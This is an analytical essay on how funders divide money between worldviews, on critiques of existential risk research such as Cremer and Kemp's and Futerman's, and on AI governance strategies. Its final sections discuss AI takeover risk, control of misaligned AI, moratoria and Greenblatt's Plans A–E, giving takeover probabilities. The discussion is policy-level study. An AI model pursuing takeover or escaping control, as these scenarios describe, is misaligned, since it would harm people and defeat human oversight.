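Managers can also agree not to undermine each other's work. Donations to gun-rights and gun-control campaigns might cancel each other out, and both groups of donors might prefer to send the money to Oxfam. Global health and animal welfare conflict in a similar way, because people tend to eat more meat as they become richer. A health funder could agree to avoid projects especially likely to expand factory farming if an animal welfare funder agreed to avoid campaigns that heavily burden the poor.

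Bargains over time are more difficult. A manager worried about AI might ask the health team for money now, arguing that the next decade is crucial, and offer to repay it with interest. When the debt falls due, a new pandemic threat may seem more important than keeping the promise. If the manager instead bets that AI will advance rapidly and loses, donors may have left the field, leaving no money to repay the health team.

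The health team may not want to wait anyway. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving explains that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone much richer and reduce the need for global health funding. That gives it a reason to spend health money sooner. Money lent now and repaid in twenty years might do much less good by then.

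A single foundation can enforce such agreements because the same leadership controls every budget, but no one has that authority over separate donors. Sempere's more basic objection is that negotiated exchange rates depend on arbitrary things, such as how stubborn each side is.

Extending his example shows how wide the range might be. Suppose the red manager lends $1 million in the first year and returns stay constant over the amounts involved. Both sides gain if the green manager repays anything between about $330,000 and $2.5 million in the second year. Almost all the benefit goes to green at the lower figure and to red at the higher one. The two worldviews don't determine where in that range the repayment should fall.

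Any repayment within the range is still better for both sides than no deal, so this is a stronger objection to treating the negotiated rate as the funder's true values than to trading at all. Sempere thinks funders would probably satisfy their preferences better by asking themselves directly how much they value each outcome, but this assumes their preferences are settled. A funder torn between worldviews may find that a rate reached by introspection is just as arbitrary and varies with how they phrase the question.

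### Which worldviews deserve a share

Even a fair method of dividing money between worldviews depends on defining those worldviews sensibly. The philosopher Richard Chappell, who recommends worldview diversification for fallible people in *The train to crazy town*, argued in 2024 that the usual divisions were poorly defined. Donors commonly separated work for people alive now, work that also included animals, and work on the long-term future. The first category seemed to rest on the beliefs that only humans matter and that only present beings matter. Chappell found neither belief especially plausible, and doubted that they could justify spending large sums on global health when other causes looked so much more cost-effective.

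He proposed a different set of categories. One would aim purely to reduce suffering, so excluding animals would make no sense. Another would aim to increase humanity's capacities by reliable means, such as keeping children healthy so they grow into productive adults. The last would fund long shots with very large potential benefits, including much of the work on existential risk. A donor choosing between them would need to decide how far to trust explicit expected-value estimates, and how the full benefits of improving human lives compare with those of reducing suffering.

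This gives global health a better justification, but it may change what a health funder should do. Care for the dying does little to build humanity's capacities, so it would have to compete with animal welfare as a way to reduce suffering. Education might deserve more money, and a funder might favour people with more opportunity to contribute to the economy over the very poorest. Chappell thinks the changes would be modest, because saving lives in poor countries is so cheap that it is still a good way to increase human capacity. But many donors fund malaria nets simply because they think it matters that a child lives. His categories do not include that belief separately, though it is probably the most common reason for giving to global health.

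### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts its 2025 grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the largest share of the couple's giving up to then had gone to global health.

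Spending on catastrophic risks has since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it expected them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million over the same period, and had passed $150 million for 2026 by the time of the announcement.

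Funding for global health has grown too. In July 2026 the organisation raised that year's commitment to charities recommended by GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. Otis Reid (2026) then announced a further $3.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

These figures don't amount to a full breakdown by worldview. A participant in the online discussion *Eric Dalva's quick takes* pointed out that Coefficient Giving used to publish an overview of its yearly giving but now features only selected grants. It is also hard to infer from the totals how credible the organisation finds each worldview. Its staff say AI spending increased because of the technology's rapid progress and the prospect of new donors. Reid says global health spending increased mainly because Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to give faster,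 which the organisation supports because it expects much more philanthropic money to arrive in the next few years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) warns that this money depends partly on the value of some extremely volatile assets and may never arrive.

Within global health and wellbeing, Coefficient Giving does much of what Sempere recommends. It now requires each dollar to do at least as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which for health projects means saving a year of healthy life for $100. Until July 2026 the bar was about twice as high. Coefficient Giving estimates that the new bar equals about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, while GiveWell was requiring 6. GiveWell would therefore have been rejecting projects better than some that Coefficient Giving was willing to fund, so moving money to GiveWell would do more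 good.

Berger also sees these grants as a modest form of worldview diversification, because they rest on stronger evidence than the organisation's riskier research and policy grants. Reid, who oversees its global health and wellbeing work, thinks the comparison of funding bars already accounts for this stronger evidence.

Comparisons between worldviews are less exact. Berger writes that the organisation tries to equalise the value of the last dollar within cause areas and "sometimes across" them, and that in some decisions more money for one worldview still means less for another. Coefficient Giving still defends diversification but has no precise formula for it. It would also like the field to depend less on any single funder, including itself, partly to reduce groupthink, so it has offered to help start new global health funds whose managers would raise money from other donors and make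 their own decisions.

Ten years of growth have weakened one of Karnofsky's reasons for spreading resources across worldviews. In 2016 he expected that, for the next decade or so, returns in a cause such as AI risk would fall steeply beyond tens of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving is on course to commit an average of more than $80 million a month to AI safety in 2026, and it sees the main limit on its impact as a shortage of staff rather than of good projects. If returns in AI safety fall more slowly than Karnofsky expected, the calculation with ten worldviews is a weaker reason to spread money. The argument from incommensurability does not depend on that calculation, but Coefficient Giving says it might choose differently if it came to believe one worldview overwhelmingly dominated the others.

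## What a single framework for existential risk can leave out

Even a funder that divides its money among several worldviews relies on researchers to identify dangers and estimate their size. If those researchers all define and measure existential risk the same way, they may all miss the same things. Cremer and Kemp argued in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the field had this problem. They wrote as insiders, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), two of the field's main research centres.

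### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call a combination of three beliefs the "techno-utopian approach". Transhumanists see value in humans becoming, or giving rise to, more intelligent beings with longer, richer lives. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, so they count creating an extra happy person as a point in an action's favour. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, people ought to choose whatever they expect to have the best effect on the very long-run future. Someone who holds all three beliefs will hope for a future with advanced technology and enormous numbers of happy posthumans, and will regard failure to reach it as an existential catastrophe.

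Cremer and Kemp accept that many researchers hold only some of these beliefs. They compare the approach to capitalism, which takes different forms in different countries. This makes their description hard to test, since anyone who rejects transhumanism can say the criticism applies to somebody else. Their evidence of the approach's influence is more concrete. By May 2021, the two papers in which Bostrom defined existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers proposing a different way of thinking about the subject had 24. They acknowledge that this comparison is imperfect, and Bostrom's papers had been in print for much longer.

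Cremer and Kemp also argue that the approach is unrepresentative. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and total utilitarians must be fewer still. Of the 760 members who replied to a World Transhumanist Association survey in 2007, 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be true, but they object that nobody knows which moral theory is correct, so it is risky to let one minority view determine what counts as a catastrophe for everyone.

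Cremer and Kemp accept that people don't have to be utilitarians to want to prevent extinction, but point out that extinction is only part of what researchers call existential risk. Someone may oppose extinction because of the suffering and terror it would involve, without thinking it a tragedy if humanity never settles other planets.

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and deliberately leaves open what that potential is. He wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level before holding a "Long Reflection" about which future to pursue. Cremer and Kemp think this order is wrong, because nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without some idea of what that potential is. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but a person who cares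 most about equality or virtue might not.

Ord's plan still works for some dangers. Cremer and Kemp concede that almost nobody would choose to live through a nuclear winter, so people with very different values can cooperate to prevent one before they agree on anything else. It works much less well when people must choose between futures that some want and others dread.

### Halting technology and emergency powers

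The definition of existential risk can also affect which remedies researchers consider. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent halt to dangerous technology would itself be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp suspected that this helped to explain why researchers who believed that most of the risk came from new technologies rarely asked how to stop those technologies.

Many in the field preferred "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which unbuilt technologies will be safer. They also don't see why adjusting the speed of many linked technologies around the world would be easier than banning a few. They cite the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research into it after the United States tried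 to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War.

One treaty about an unproven weapon is weak evidence that states would give up something as profitable as AI. Bostrom's definition rules out only a permanent halt, so someone who accepts it could consistently support a moratorium of several decades. The definition therefore cannot fully explain why researchers neglected that option. As further evidence, however, Cremer and Kemp note that people in the field were often willing to restrict dangerous biological experiments but not AI research. One possible reason is that a ban on the experiments seems more feasible. Another is that the techno-utopian future depends on AI but not on making viruses more dangerous.

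Cremer and Kemp worry most that research on existential risk could itself cause harm. Governments have often used security threats to justify extraordinary powers and then kept them, and a government could use the threat of human extinction to justify almost anything. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it gave the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons because of the threat of sudden nuclear war. According to one study of natural disasters, more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the disaster.

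Cremer and Kemp's main example from the field is Bostrom's essay on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let small groups destroy civilisation. He describes a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, monitored by officials who can send in the police. A sympathetic reader would say he was only working out what an imaginary technology would require. Cremer and Kemp reply that he published the essay in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted it to a wide audience.

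Their evidence of harm is still indirect. It comes from how governments responded to terrorism and nuclear war, and they name no government that seized powers because of existential risk research. But the reasoning they fear is easy to reproduce, since anyone who follows maxipok would choose the authoritarian world government in Forethought's bioterrorism example.

### What Cremer and Kemp would change

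They want researchers to separate the science of catastrophe from its ethics. One group could then estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everyone without deciding whether technological stagnation would be a tragedy. They also ask researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions openly, and to learn from climate science and disaster research.

Cremer and Kemp consider democratic reform the most important change to the field of existential risk. They want a wider range of people in the field, partly because they believe diverse groups make better judgements, and they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to consider its policy recommendations. Bostrom has argued that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives. Cremer and Kemp think citizens would never agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a minute improvement in the odds of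 an intergalactic civilisation, and that their veto would make the field safer.

They also cite surveys showing little public support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. But they mention that experts often complain that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If that caution delays the replacement of coal, or of crops that cannot survive heat, it adds to one risk while reducing another. Citizens' assemblies may be a fairer way to choose between such risks, but they will not always choose the smaller one.

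### One crop failure in two frameworks

Cremer and Kemp think researchers rely too much on lists of separate hazards, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI. This criticism of method does not depend on their view of democracy or of utilitarianism. Climate scientists and disaster researchers usually divide risk into hazard, vulnerability and exposure. If someone with a peanut allergy walks into a room containing peanuts, the peanuts are the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the room is the exposure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also counts the risks that arise from people's responses.

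Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) applied these ideas to existential risk in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. They criticise researchers for concentrating on catastrophes that have a single origin and would kill everyone directly, and call for research on humanity's vulnerabilities and exposures as well. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) sort scenarios by the critical systems that break down, how the damage spreads globally, and the failures of prevention or response that let it continue.

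Suppose drought ruins the harvest in several grain-exporting countries in the same year. Governments ban exports, prices soar, and countries that import most of their food run short. Two of these importers have nuclear weapons and an old border dispute, and they go to war.

A researcher who asks which hazards could kill everyone would exclude a drought but keep nuclear war. The researcher would then recommend arms control and better communication between the two governments involved. Ord's version of this framework is less strict because he also counts "risk factors", which make the direct risks more likely. A funder who follows him might spend something on food security, in proportion to how much hunger raises the chance of war.

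A researcher who follows Liu and colleagues would ask why a drought could do so much damage. The vulnerabilities are small grain reserves and dependence on a few crops, and the people exposed are those who rely on imports. The researcher would recommend larger reserves, more varied crops and emergency sources of food. In Avin and colleagues' classification, the critical system is the food supply, the damage spreads through trade and export bans, and the response fails because governments hoard grain rather than share it. An agreement to keep exports moving would help after a drought, and also after a volcanic eruption or a pandemic that disrupted shipping, because both could also damage the food supply. The classification is partly meant to find such overlaps.

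An example with invented numbers shows when the choice of framework matters. Suppose the chance of a severe crop failure this century is 20 per cent, and the chance of nuclear war is 5 per cent without a crop failure and 10 per cent with one. Normally, 2 per cent of such wars would lead to an existential catastrophe, but that figure might rise to 10 per cent if food stocks are already empty when war breaks out.

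| Action | Total risk if a crop failure does not make war deadlier | Total risk if it makes war five times as deadly |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.12% | 0.28% |
| Halve the chance of war | 0.06% | 0.14% |
| Build reserves that cancel all effects of a crop failure | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Preventing war is the better project if hunger only makes war more likely, but building food reserves is better if hunger also makes war much deadlier. In the second case, a researcher who always uses the ordinary 2 per cent figure for deadliness will miss more than half of the total risk. The danger doesn't show in the list because the list has only one entry for nuclear war, with one figure for how deadly it is.

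Someone who works with lists could add these conditional probabilities, but people may be less likely to look for them. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim suggests that catastrophes with one specific source get more attention because they are easier to understand and imagine than a complicated interplay of failures. But studying vulnerability shows only that the figure matters, not whether it is 2 per cent or 10. Someone still has to estimate it before a funder can choose between grain and diplomacy.

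Cremer and Kemp add that listing risks favours the speculative ones. AI stays near the top because nobody can yet rule out every scenario in which it kills everyone, whereas researchers dismiss climate change because they can trace its effects and find none that would. The complaint about unequal standards of proof is fair, but the amount of data on a risk is a poor guide to its size. Ranking well-documented dangers higher would have put nuclear weapons very low in 1938. The complaint about AI also dates from 2021, and the technology is now much less hypothetical.

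Some institutions outside the field already combine the two methods. *What could go wrong?*, an online article on catalogues of global crises, describes a 2023 report for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction. The report starts from hazards, but looks for those that could set off a global cascade when combined with certain vulnerabilities and exposures.

### Futerman's critique of separate causes

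Listing hazards also affects how people organise their work. Gideon Futerman criticised this in the 2022 talk *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, given at a conference for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and supplies much of the field's money and staff. Futerman had taken part in a research fellowship in Cambridge that sorted its fellows into AI, climate change, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and a miscellaneous group. The conference's app offered two categories for AI but none for vulnerability or systemic risk. Neither the fellowship nor the app had an obvious place for someone who wanted to study how a pandemic might disrupt the food supply.

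Futerman calls the usual method the "simple" approach and contrasts it with a "complex" one, which treats risk as emerging from a tightly connected world. He doubts that anyone can separate direct risks from indirect ones. For example, a pandemic might spread through international trade, and a famine might follow because governments restrict transport and climate change has already damaged harvests. If civilisation collapses only because of the combination, it makes little sense to ask which part was the existential risk.

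Futerman's own research is on solar geoengineering, which means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. This would reduce the stress that climate change puts on societies. It could also cause conflict, and if another disaster stopped it suddenly, temperatures would rise very fast. Futerman's early work suggested that if that disaster were a nuclear war, losing geoengineering might slightly moderate the effects, because soot from the war would cool the planet. Interactions between hazards can therefore reduce harm as well as increase it, so researchers have to study each case.

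Futerman wants to keep the simple approach, which he compares to Newtonian physics because it is incomplete but makes progress much easier. Ord, whose book was one of Futerman's main targets, replied in the online discussion of the talk that it was good to have both simple and complex models. He preferred to start with a simple model and add complexity only to correct a glaring fault, because a complicated model may fit past events too closely, and other people may have to spend just as long on it to check it. He was happy to wait for important results from those who preferred complex models.

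Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, cited as an example Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson's study of how well island nations would survive various global disasters. New Zealand grows plenty of food, but it moves that food by road and has closed its only oil refinery, so a disaster that cut off imported fuel could leave people hungry. Belfield thought that someone who examined hazards one at a time would probably have missed this. The finding gives the government something specific to consider, which general statements about interconnection do not. Another participant made that point more bluntly, saying that nobody disputes that complex phenomena are complex and asking advocates of complexity for testable models.

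John Halstead, who wrote a long report on climate change and existential risk, had a more basic objection. He said he had already studied cascades, including one from climate change through civil conflict and political instability to war between states. Economic models typically estimate the damage from climate change at 1 to 5 per cent of GDP, compared with a world without it. He argued that if a problem of that size could destroy civilisation through a cascade, so could many others with similar economic costs, such as bad monetary policy, housing regulation and antibiotic resistance. Together, these risks would make doom almost certain, and it would be hard to explain how humanity had survived this long.

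Futerman answered that economic models work poorly under extreme conditions, and that many of the eleven other problems Halstead named may indeed contribute to systemic risk. Their combined risk is less alarming than Halstead suggests. If each worked like climate change, it might add between 0.01 and 1 percentage point, and the total would be between about 0.1 and 10 per cent if they acted independently. Near-certain doom would require several hundred problems at the top of the range.

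His argument does show that a funder cannot set priorities from connections alone. If almost every policy failure could contribute to collapse, a funder needs to know which contribute most, and the complex approach has not yet produced a ranking. Futerman himself guessed that climate change adds between less than 0.01 and 2 percentage points to overall existential risk. It would deserve a large budget at the top of that range and hardly any at the bottom. A list of hazards may leave things out, but it lets a funder compare the items on it.

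Part of the dispute over climate change comes from definitions. Ord puts the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at about 0.1 per cent, counting only outcomes in which humanity loses nearly all its long-term potential. In the discussion he estimated the chance of a deep collapse of civilisation at about 1 per cent, and expected that humanity would usually recover. A funder who accepts Ord's estimates but also counts such collapses will therefore put the risk about ten times higher.

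### The 2023 statement

In May 2023, FHI and CSER held a four-day workshop on pluralism in existential risk research. Futerman then coordinated and largely wrote the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which 18 participants signed. They included Sandberg of FHI and Beard of CSER, as well as the director of Stanford's existential risk initiative and Thorstad, who doubts that existential risk is very high. Not all signatories endorsed every point.

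The signatories give four reasons for pluralism. One is that evidence about existential risk is too sparse for anyone to make a decisive case for one approach, so it is prudent to develop several. Another is that disagreement can lead people to ideas that none of them would have reached alone. Futerman later suggested that the field would have considered a pause in developing advanced AI much earlier if experts on AI and on geoengineering had talked to one another more. That is plausible, because people who study geoengineering have long debated whether anyone should develop it at all, but nobody can check it.

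Their third reason is political. Governments make many of the decisions that affect existential risk, and people with different theories can campaign for the same policy without agreeing about the distant future. For example, one person might want grain reserves to prevent extinction and another to protect the poor from high prices. The last reason is ethical uncertainty. Since none of the signatories can be sure which moral theory is right, they want people with different theories to have a voice and some power.

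This would mean more research from fields such as archaeology, anthropology and political science, more participation from outside northern Europe and the United States, and a wider discussion of what existential risk is. The signatories note that some people see it as inseparable from threats to particular communities and their "worlds". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory* (2021), takes a similar view and criticises Bostrom for playing down past genocides and the suffering of Indigenous peoples. It cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who objects to treating the present danger as wholly unprecedented. People whose societies have been through a catastrophe may know something about surviving one, but a framework that considers only the survival of the whole species gives researchers little reason to ask them.

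The signatories also want many people, not just a few funders, to decide which approaches receive support. They acknowledge that a pluralistic community takes time, money and energy to build, and that its most influential members would have to give up some power. There would also be more conflict, and people in the field would find it harder to converge quickly on shared views, including about priorities. The loss of agreed priorities could be serious if a danger is close. The signatories think pluralism is worth these drawbacks, but they do not estimate how large the drawbacks would be.

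### An ecological case for preventing catastrophe

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank, has published its own statement in favour of pluralism, with a clearer example of what a different ethical view might add. Its researcher Andrea Owe defends ecocentrism, the view that the ultimate goal is for ecosystems to flourish. In *Greening the universe*, Owe argues that humanity should eventually establish living ecosystems across the cosmos. A global catastrophe could prevent this, so avoiding one is urgent.

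Owe agrees with many utilitarians that distant places and times matter equally and that people should do as much good as possible, but disagrees with them about what is good. A utilitarian could welcome a galaxy full of happy digital minds with no plants or animals in it, while an ecocentrist would see an enormous loss. The two have little to disagree about when it comes to preventing a pandemic next year. When Owe and GCRI's other researchers write together, they sometimes avoid taking a position on ecocentrism to concentrate on the views they share.

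This supports the claim that people with different values can form coalitions. It is weaker evidence that ethical pluralism changes what the field should do now, because utilitarians had already reached Owe's near-term conclusion. GCRI also limits its pluralism by firmly rejecting ethical views that imply people should make a global catastrophe more likely, though it thinks researchers can learn from studying them.

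### Which differences to include

The signatories of the 2023 statement set no such limit, and critics quickly noticed. A commenter called quinn complained online that it praised pluralism without identifying which neglected ideas deserved another look and which deserved their neglect. Futerman conceded that the statement was vague, but said it had to be for people with such different views to sign it. He then listed some of the work he had in mind, which would be far more useful to a funder than the statement. His examples included research that starts from vulnerability, maps of how disasters lead to one another, and studies of the organisations that create the most risk.

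Halstead thought the vagueness concealed a political preference. He argued that if differences are always a strength, the field should want many more supporters of Donald Trump, homophobes and people who would like China to invade Taiwan. Since the signatories presumably did not want this, he concluded that they really wanted the kinds of diversity the political left favours. Another commenter, Larks, said that the field was already overwhelmingly left-wing and asked how it might attract conservatives.

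Futerman denied any hidden aim and pointed to the range of people who had signed. He said he would exclude racists, partly because they drive people away, and that the community would have to negotiate its other boundaries over time. He also suggested that someone should develop an approach to existential risk based on the ideas of Edmund Burke, an eighteenth-century thinker whom many conservatives admire. Florian Jehn, a signatory, added that policies considered left-wing in the United States are often centrist in Europe.

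These replies answer the charge of dishonesty better than the charge of imbalance. The signatories call for more diversity of geography, class, culture, gender, race and ability but omit political outlook, though they mention elsewhere that they disagree about politics. GCRI includes political ideology among the kinds of pluralism it values. Conservatives might well contribute, since the wish to preserve what exists is close to the field's purpose.

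Halstead also argued that the world would have less variety if effective altruism became more like other movements that try to do good. He estimated that it makes up less than 1 per cent of them, and most of the others already have a left-wing outlook. Futerman answered that the statement concerned existential risk research, not effective altruism. By his own account, though, effective altruism dominates that research, so the two are hard to separate. Halstead's point is a good reason to keep at least one community with a strict and unusual method, but a much weaker reason for that community to control most of the money for a subject that affects everybody.

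Another critic, Oscar Delaney, liked the idea of funding more unorthodox research but raised a practical problem: selectors who look for more qualities at once will get less of each. If they give weight to background, they may have to accept less originality or mathematical skill. Futerman replied that the existing criteria were not good at finding originality anyway, and suggested that funders could hold a lottery among proposals above a certain standard. He also gave an example in which geographical diversity may have saved money. He believed that a large research team funded by a programme for geoengineering research in developing countries had cost less than one fellowship programme in Cambridge.

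According to a commenter familiar with CSER's internal discussions, the centre wanted to make room for unorthodox approaches, but its more activist groups promoted theirs so energetically that outsiders took them to represent the whole centre. Many of their colleagues disagreed with them or were indifferent, and it was harder for these colleagues' own, quieter unorthodox ideas to thrive. People in a field can therefore believe that it has become more diverse when one dominant view has only replaced another. Futerman agreed that this was a real problem and admitted that he was one of the loud people. He hoped that spreading control of funding would help people who were less assertive or had less money. It might, though whoever distributes the funds will probably also notice the most vocal people more easily.

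By March 2024, some of the leading opponents, including Kemp and Ord, had signed the same document, *Essential Principles for Long-Term Survival* (CSER, 2024). Jaan Tallinn, the technology investor who co-founded CSER, also supported it. The signatories recall that eminent academics once predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions, and that others warned of human "degeneration". The campaigns that followed did great harm to people whom experts judged unfit to make their own decisions about having children. The signatories conclude that researchers should seek out contrasting views and be open about their evidence. They regard scientific methods and peer review as essential for identifying and measuring threats, but believe everyone must have a say in how society responds.

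This division of labour resembles the one Cremer and Kemp proposed. It also partly answers Halstead, who had asked Futerman the year before how anyone could support both radical democracy and deference to peer-reviewed science, since a majority of voters might be climate sceptics. Under the 2024 principles, scientists would estimate how much the planet will warm and citizens would decide what to do about it. The principles don't cover cases in which citizens reject the estimate. Many existential risks also have no settled estimate, and Futerman doubts that anyone can be an expert on events that have never happened.

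## One plan or several against the same risk

People who agree that AI is the most urgent existential risk still disagree about what to do, partly because they have so little evidence. According to Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, neither expertise in AI nor forecasting methods can reliably predict how the technology will develop. The think tank suggests that people also test their strategies against several possible futures. Few strategies look good in all of them, so anyone who does this has to choose whether to bet on one future or prepare for several.

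### Theories of victory

In 2024 the same think tank urged people who work on AI policy to state their "theory of victory", a term from warfare. A theory of victory describes an end state in which the risk is negligible, permanently or at least for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully, and a strategy for reaching that state. A theory of change, by contrast, can stop at a more modest goal, such as a law that requires safety tests.

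The early debate about nuclear weapons shows why it helps to separate the two parts. In 1945 Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to impose disarmament on other countries, by war if necessary. Albert Einstein rejected preventive war and called for a world government. Both men wanted central control of the weapons, but they disagreed about how to achieve it. The world instead came to rely on deterrence, which doesn't qualify as an end state in this sense because it works only while the nuclear powers behave rationally.

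For AI, the think tank considered three theories of victory. A moratorium would stop development above some level of capability. An "AI leviathan", meaning a single well-controlled AI system or an agency equipped with one, would prevent anyone else from building dangerous AI. "Defensive acceleration" would keep protective technologies ahead of destructive ones. Each would be hard to sustain. If algorithms keep improving, for example, a permanent moratorium might eventually have to cover laptops, whereas one lasting ten or twenty years could probably focus on data centres.

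### How the best strategy changes with circumstances

Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compare three more concrete strategies for transformative AI, which they define as AI that could replace a human remote worker in any economically or scientifically important task.

Under cooperative development, governments and companies use regulation and partnerships to give trustworthy developers a head start, which they use to build defences, such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered viruses, before dangerous AI spreads. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies effectively nationalises the leading AI companies, builds transformative AI first and uses its lead to stop everyone else. Under a global moratorium, countries jointly limit the computing power available for training advanced AI, to allow time for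 research and new institutions. *A Narrow Path*, a report by supporters of this strategy, calls for a pause of 20 years.

The strategy Martin and colleagues prefer depends mainly on how much time is left and on the difficulty of alignment, which means getting powerful AI systems to act as people intend.

| Difficulty of alignment | Under 5 years left | 5 to 20 years left | Over 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
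| Easy: current training methods are enough | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate: techniques that are still experimental are enough | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stricter oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard: researchers need fundamentally new approaches, or alignment is impossible | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

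If alignment is very hard, it makes no difference who wins a race, because the winner cannot control what it has built. If alignment is easy but time is short, the main dangers are misuse and war, and a single accountable project might contain them better than a dozen competing companies could. If more than 20 years remain, ordinary regulation has time to mature, and a race would only use up that time.

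They drew up these preferences for someone who starts out indifferent between the three strategies and thinks all are possible in principle. They think some of the strategies are more achievable than others. Cooperative development is closest to what Western governments already do, and a moratorium is the hardest to bring about. They also warn that a moratorium could be worse than none if it slows only the most careful developers.

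The grid is also less useful to someone who doesn't know which row applies. Suppose cooperative development carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe if alignment is easy and 60 per cent if it is very hard, while a moratorium that holds carries a 10 per cent risk either way, because countries might go to war over enforcing it. The moratorium is then safer for anyone who thinks there is more than about a 14 per cent chance that alignment is very hard. That includes someone who is 80 per cent confident in the top row, where alignment is easy, but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is very hard.

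Supporters of a halt tend to be far more pessimistic than that. MIRI (2025), a research institute that has long warned about losing control of AI, thinks that by far the most likely result is that everyone dies, even if every country bans frontier AI development except for a single project under tight international control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of a possible treaty. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people in almost every field. The paper accepts that the treaty would give up the United States' technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets through inspections. It still favors the treaty because it considers a race more dangerous.

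AI development could also be slowed without a complete halt. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which decisions by the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the scenario includes a verified ban on runaway "intelligence explosions", but only 8 per cent of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that, under the plan, companies in several countries would continue to develop AI, over perhaps a decade rather than a single year.

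### Steps that help under several plans

Someone who cannot choose between these strategies can look for actions that help under most of them. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, rates nine high-level visions of how the world might handle powerful AI. It rates each vision on how feasible it is and how well it deals with three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, wars caused by competition over AI, and a small group of people using AI to concentrate power. The visions differ in how much governments intervene, how centralised AI development becomes, and how the major powers interact.

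Better cybersecurity at AI companies looks valuable in almost all of the nine visions. A larger American lead over China is more divisive because it looks less valuable in visions aimed at preserving an international balance of power. Which vision seems best depends partly on open questions, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states.

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* applies a similar method to Europe, selecting twenty policies to perform well across five scenarios. They include using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks and building a high-security data centre under European control.

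A policy that lowers risk in every scenario can do less good on average than one that helps in only one, even though it sounds safer. Suppose one policy lowers risk by one percentage point in every scenario, while another lowers it by ten points in a single scenario and does nothing elsewhere. If that scenario has a 20 per cent chance of happening, the second policy lowers risk by two points on average, twice as much as the first. Policies that everyone supports may also be ones that others would have introduced anyway.

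Analysts sometimes disagree about which policies are robust. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, sorts possible futures into four plans. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down and check that the other complies. Under Plan B, the American government builds a lead of at least a year without such an agreement and uses it for alignment research. Under Plan C, companies lead the race but at least try to save some time for alignment. Under Plan D, the leading company is unconcerned and only a handful of its employees work on the risks.

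Marsh thinks some preparations would make Plan A more likely and do little harm under the other plans. One is a registry of who owns advanced AI chips and where they are. Another is equipment that would let a data centre run approved AI models but not train new ones. He is much less sure about highly secure data centres, although he accepts that they would make AI models far harder to steal. He groups them with policies that strengthen the United States against China, which might push China towards a deal or make the United States less interested in one. Delaney and colleagues' most widely useful objective can therefore become contentious once someone proposes a particular way of achieving it.

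The plan with the best outcome may be the wrong one to work on. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates the chance of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a serious effort. He still recommends putting most work into improving Plans C and D. Marsh also thinks these two are the most likely, but gives priority to moving the world towards A or B.

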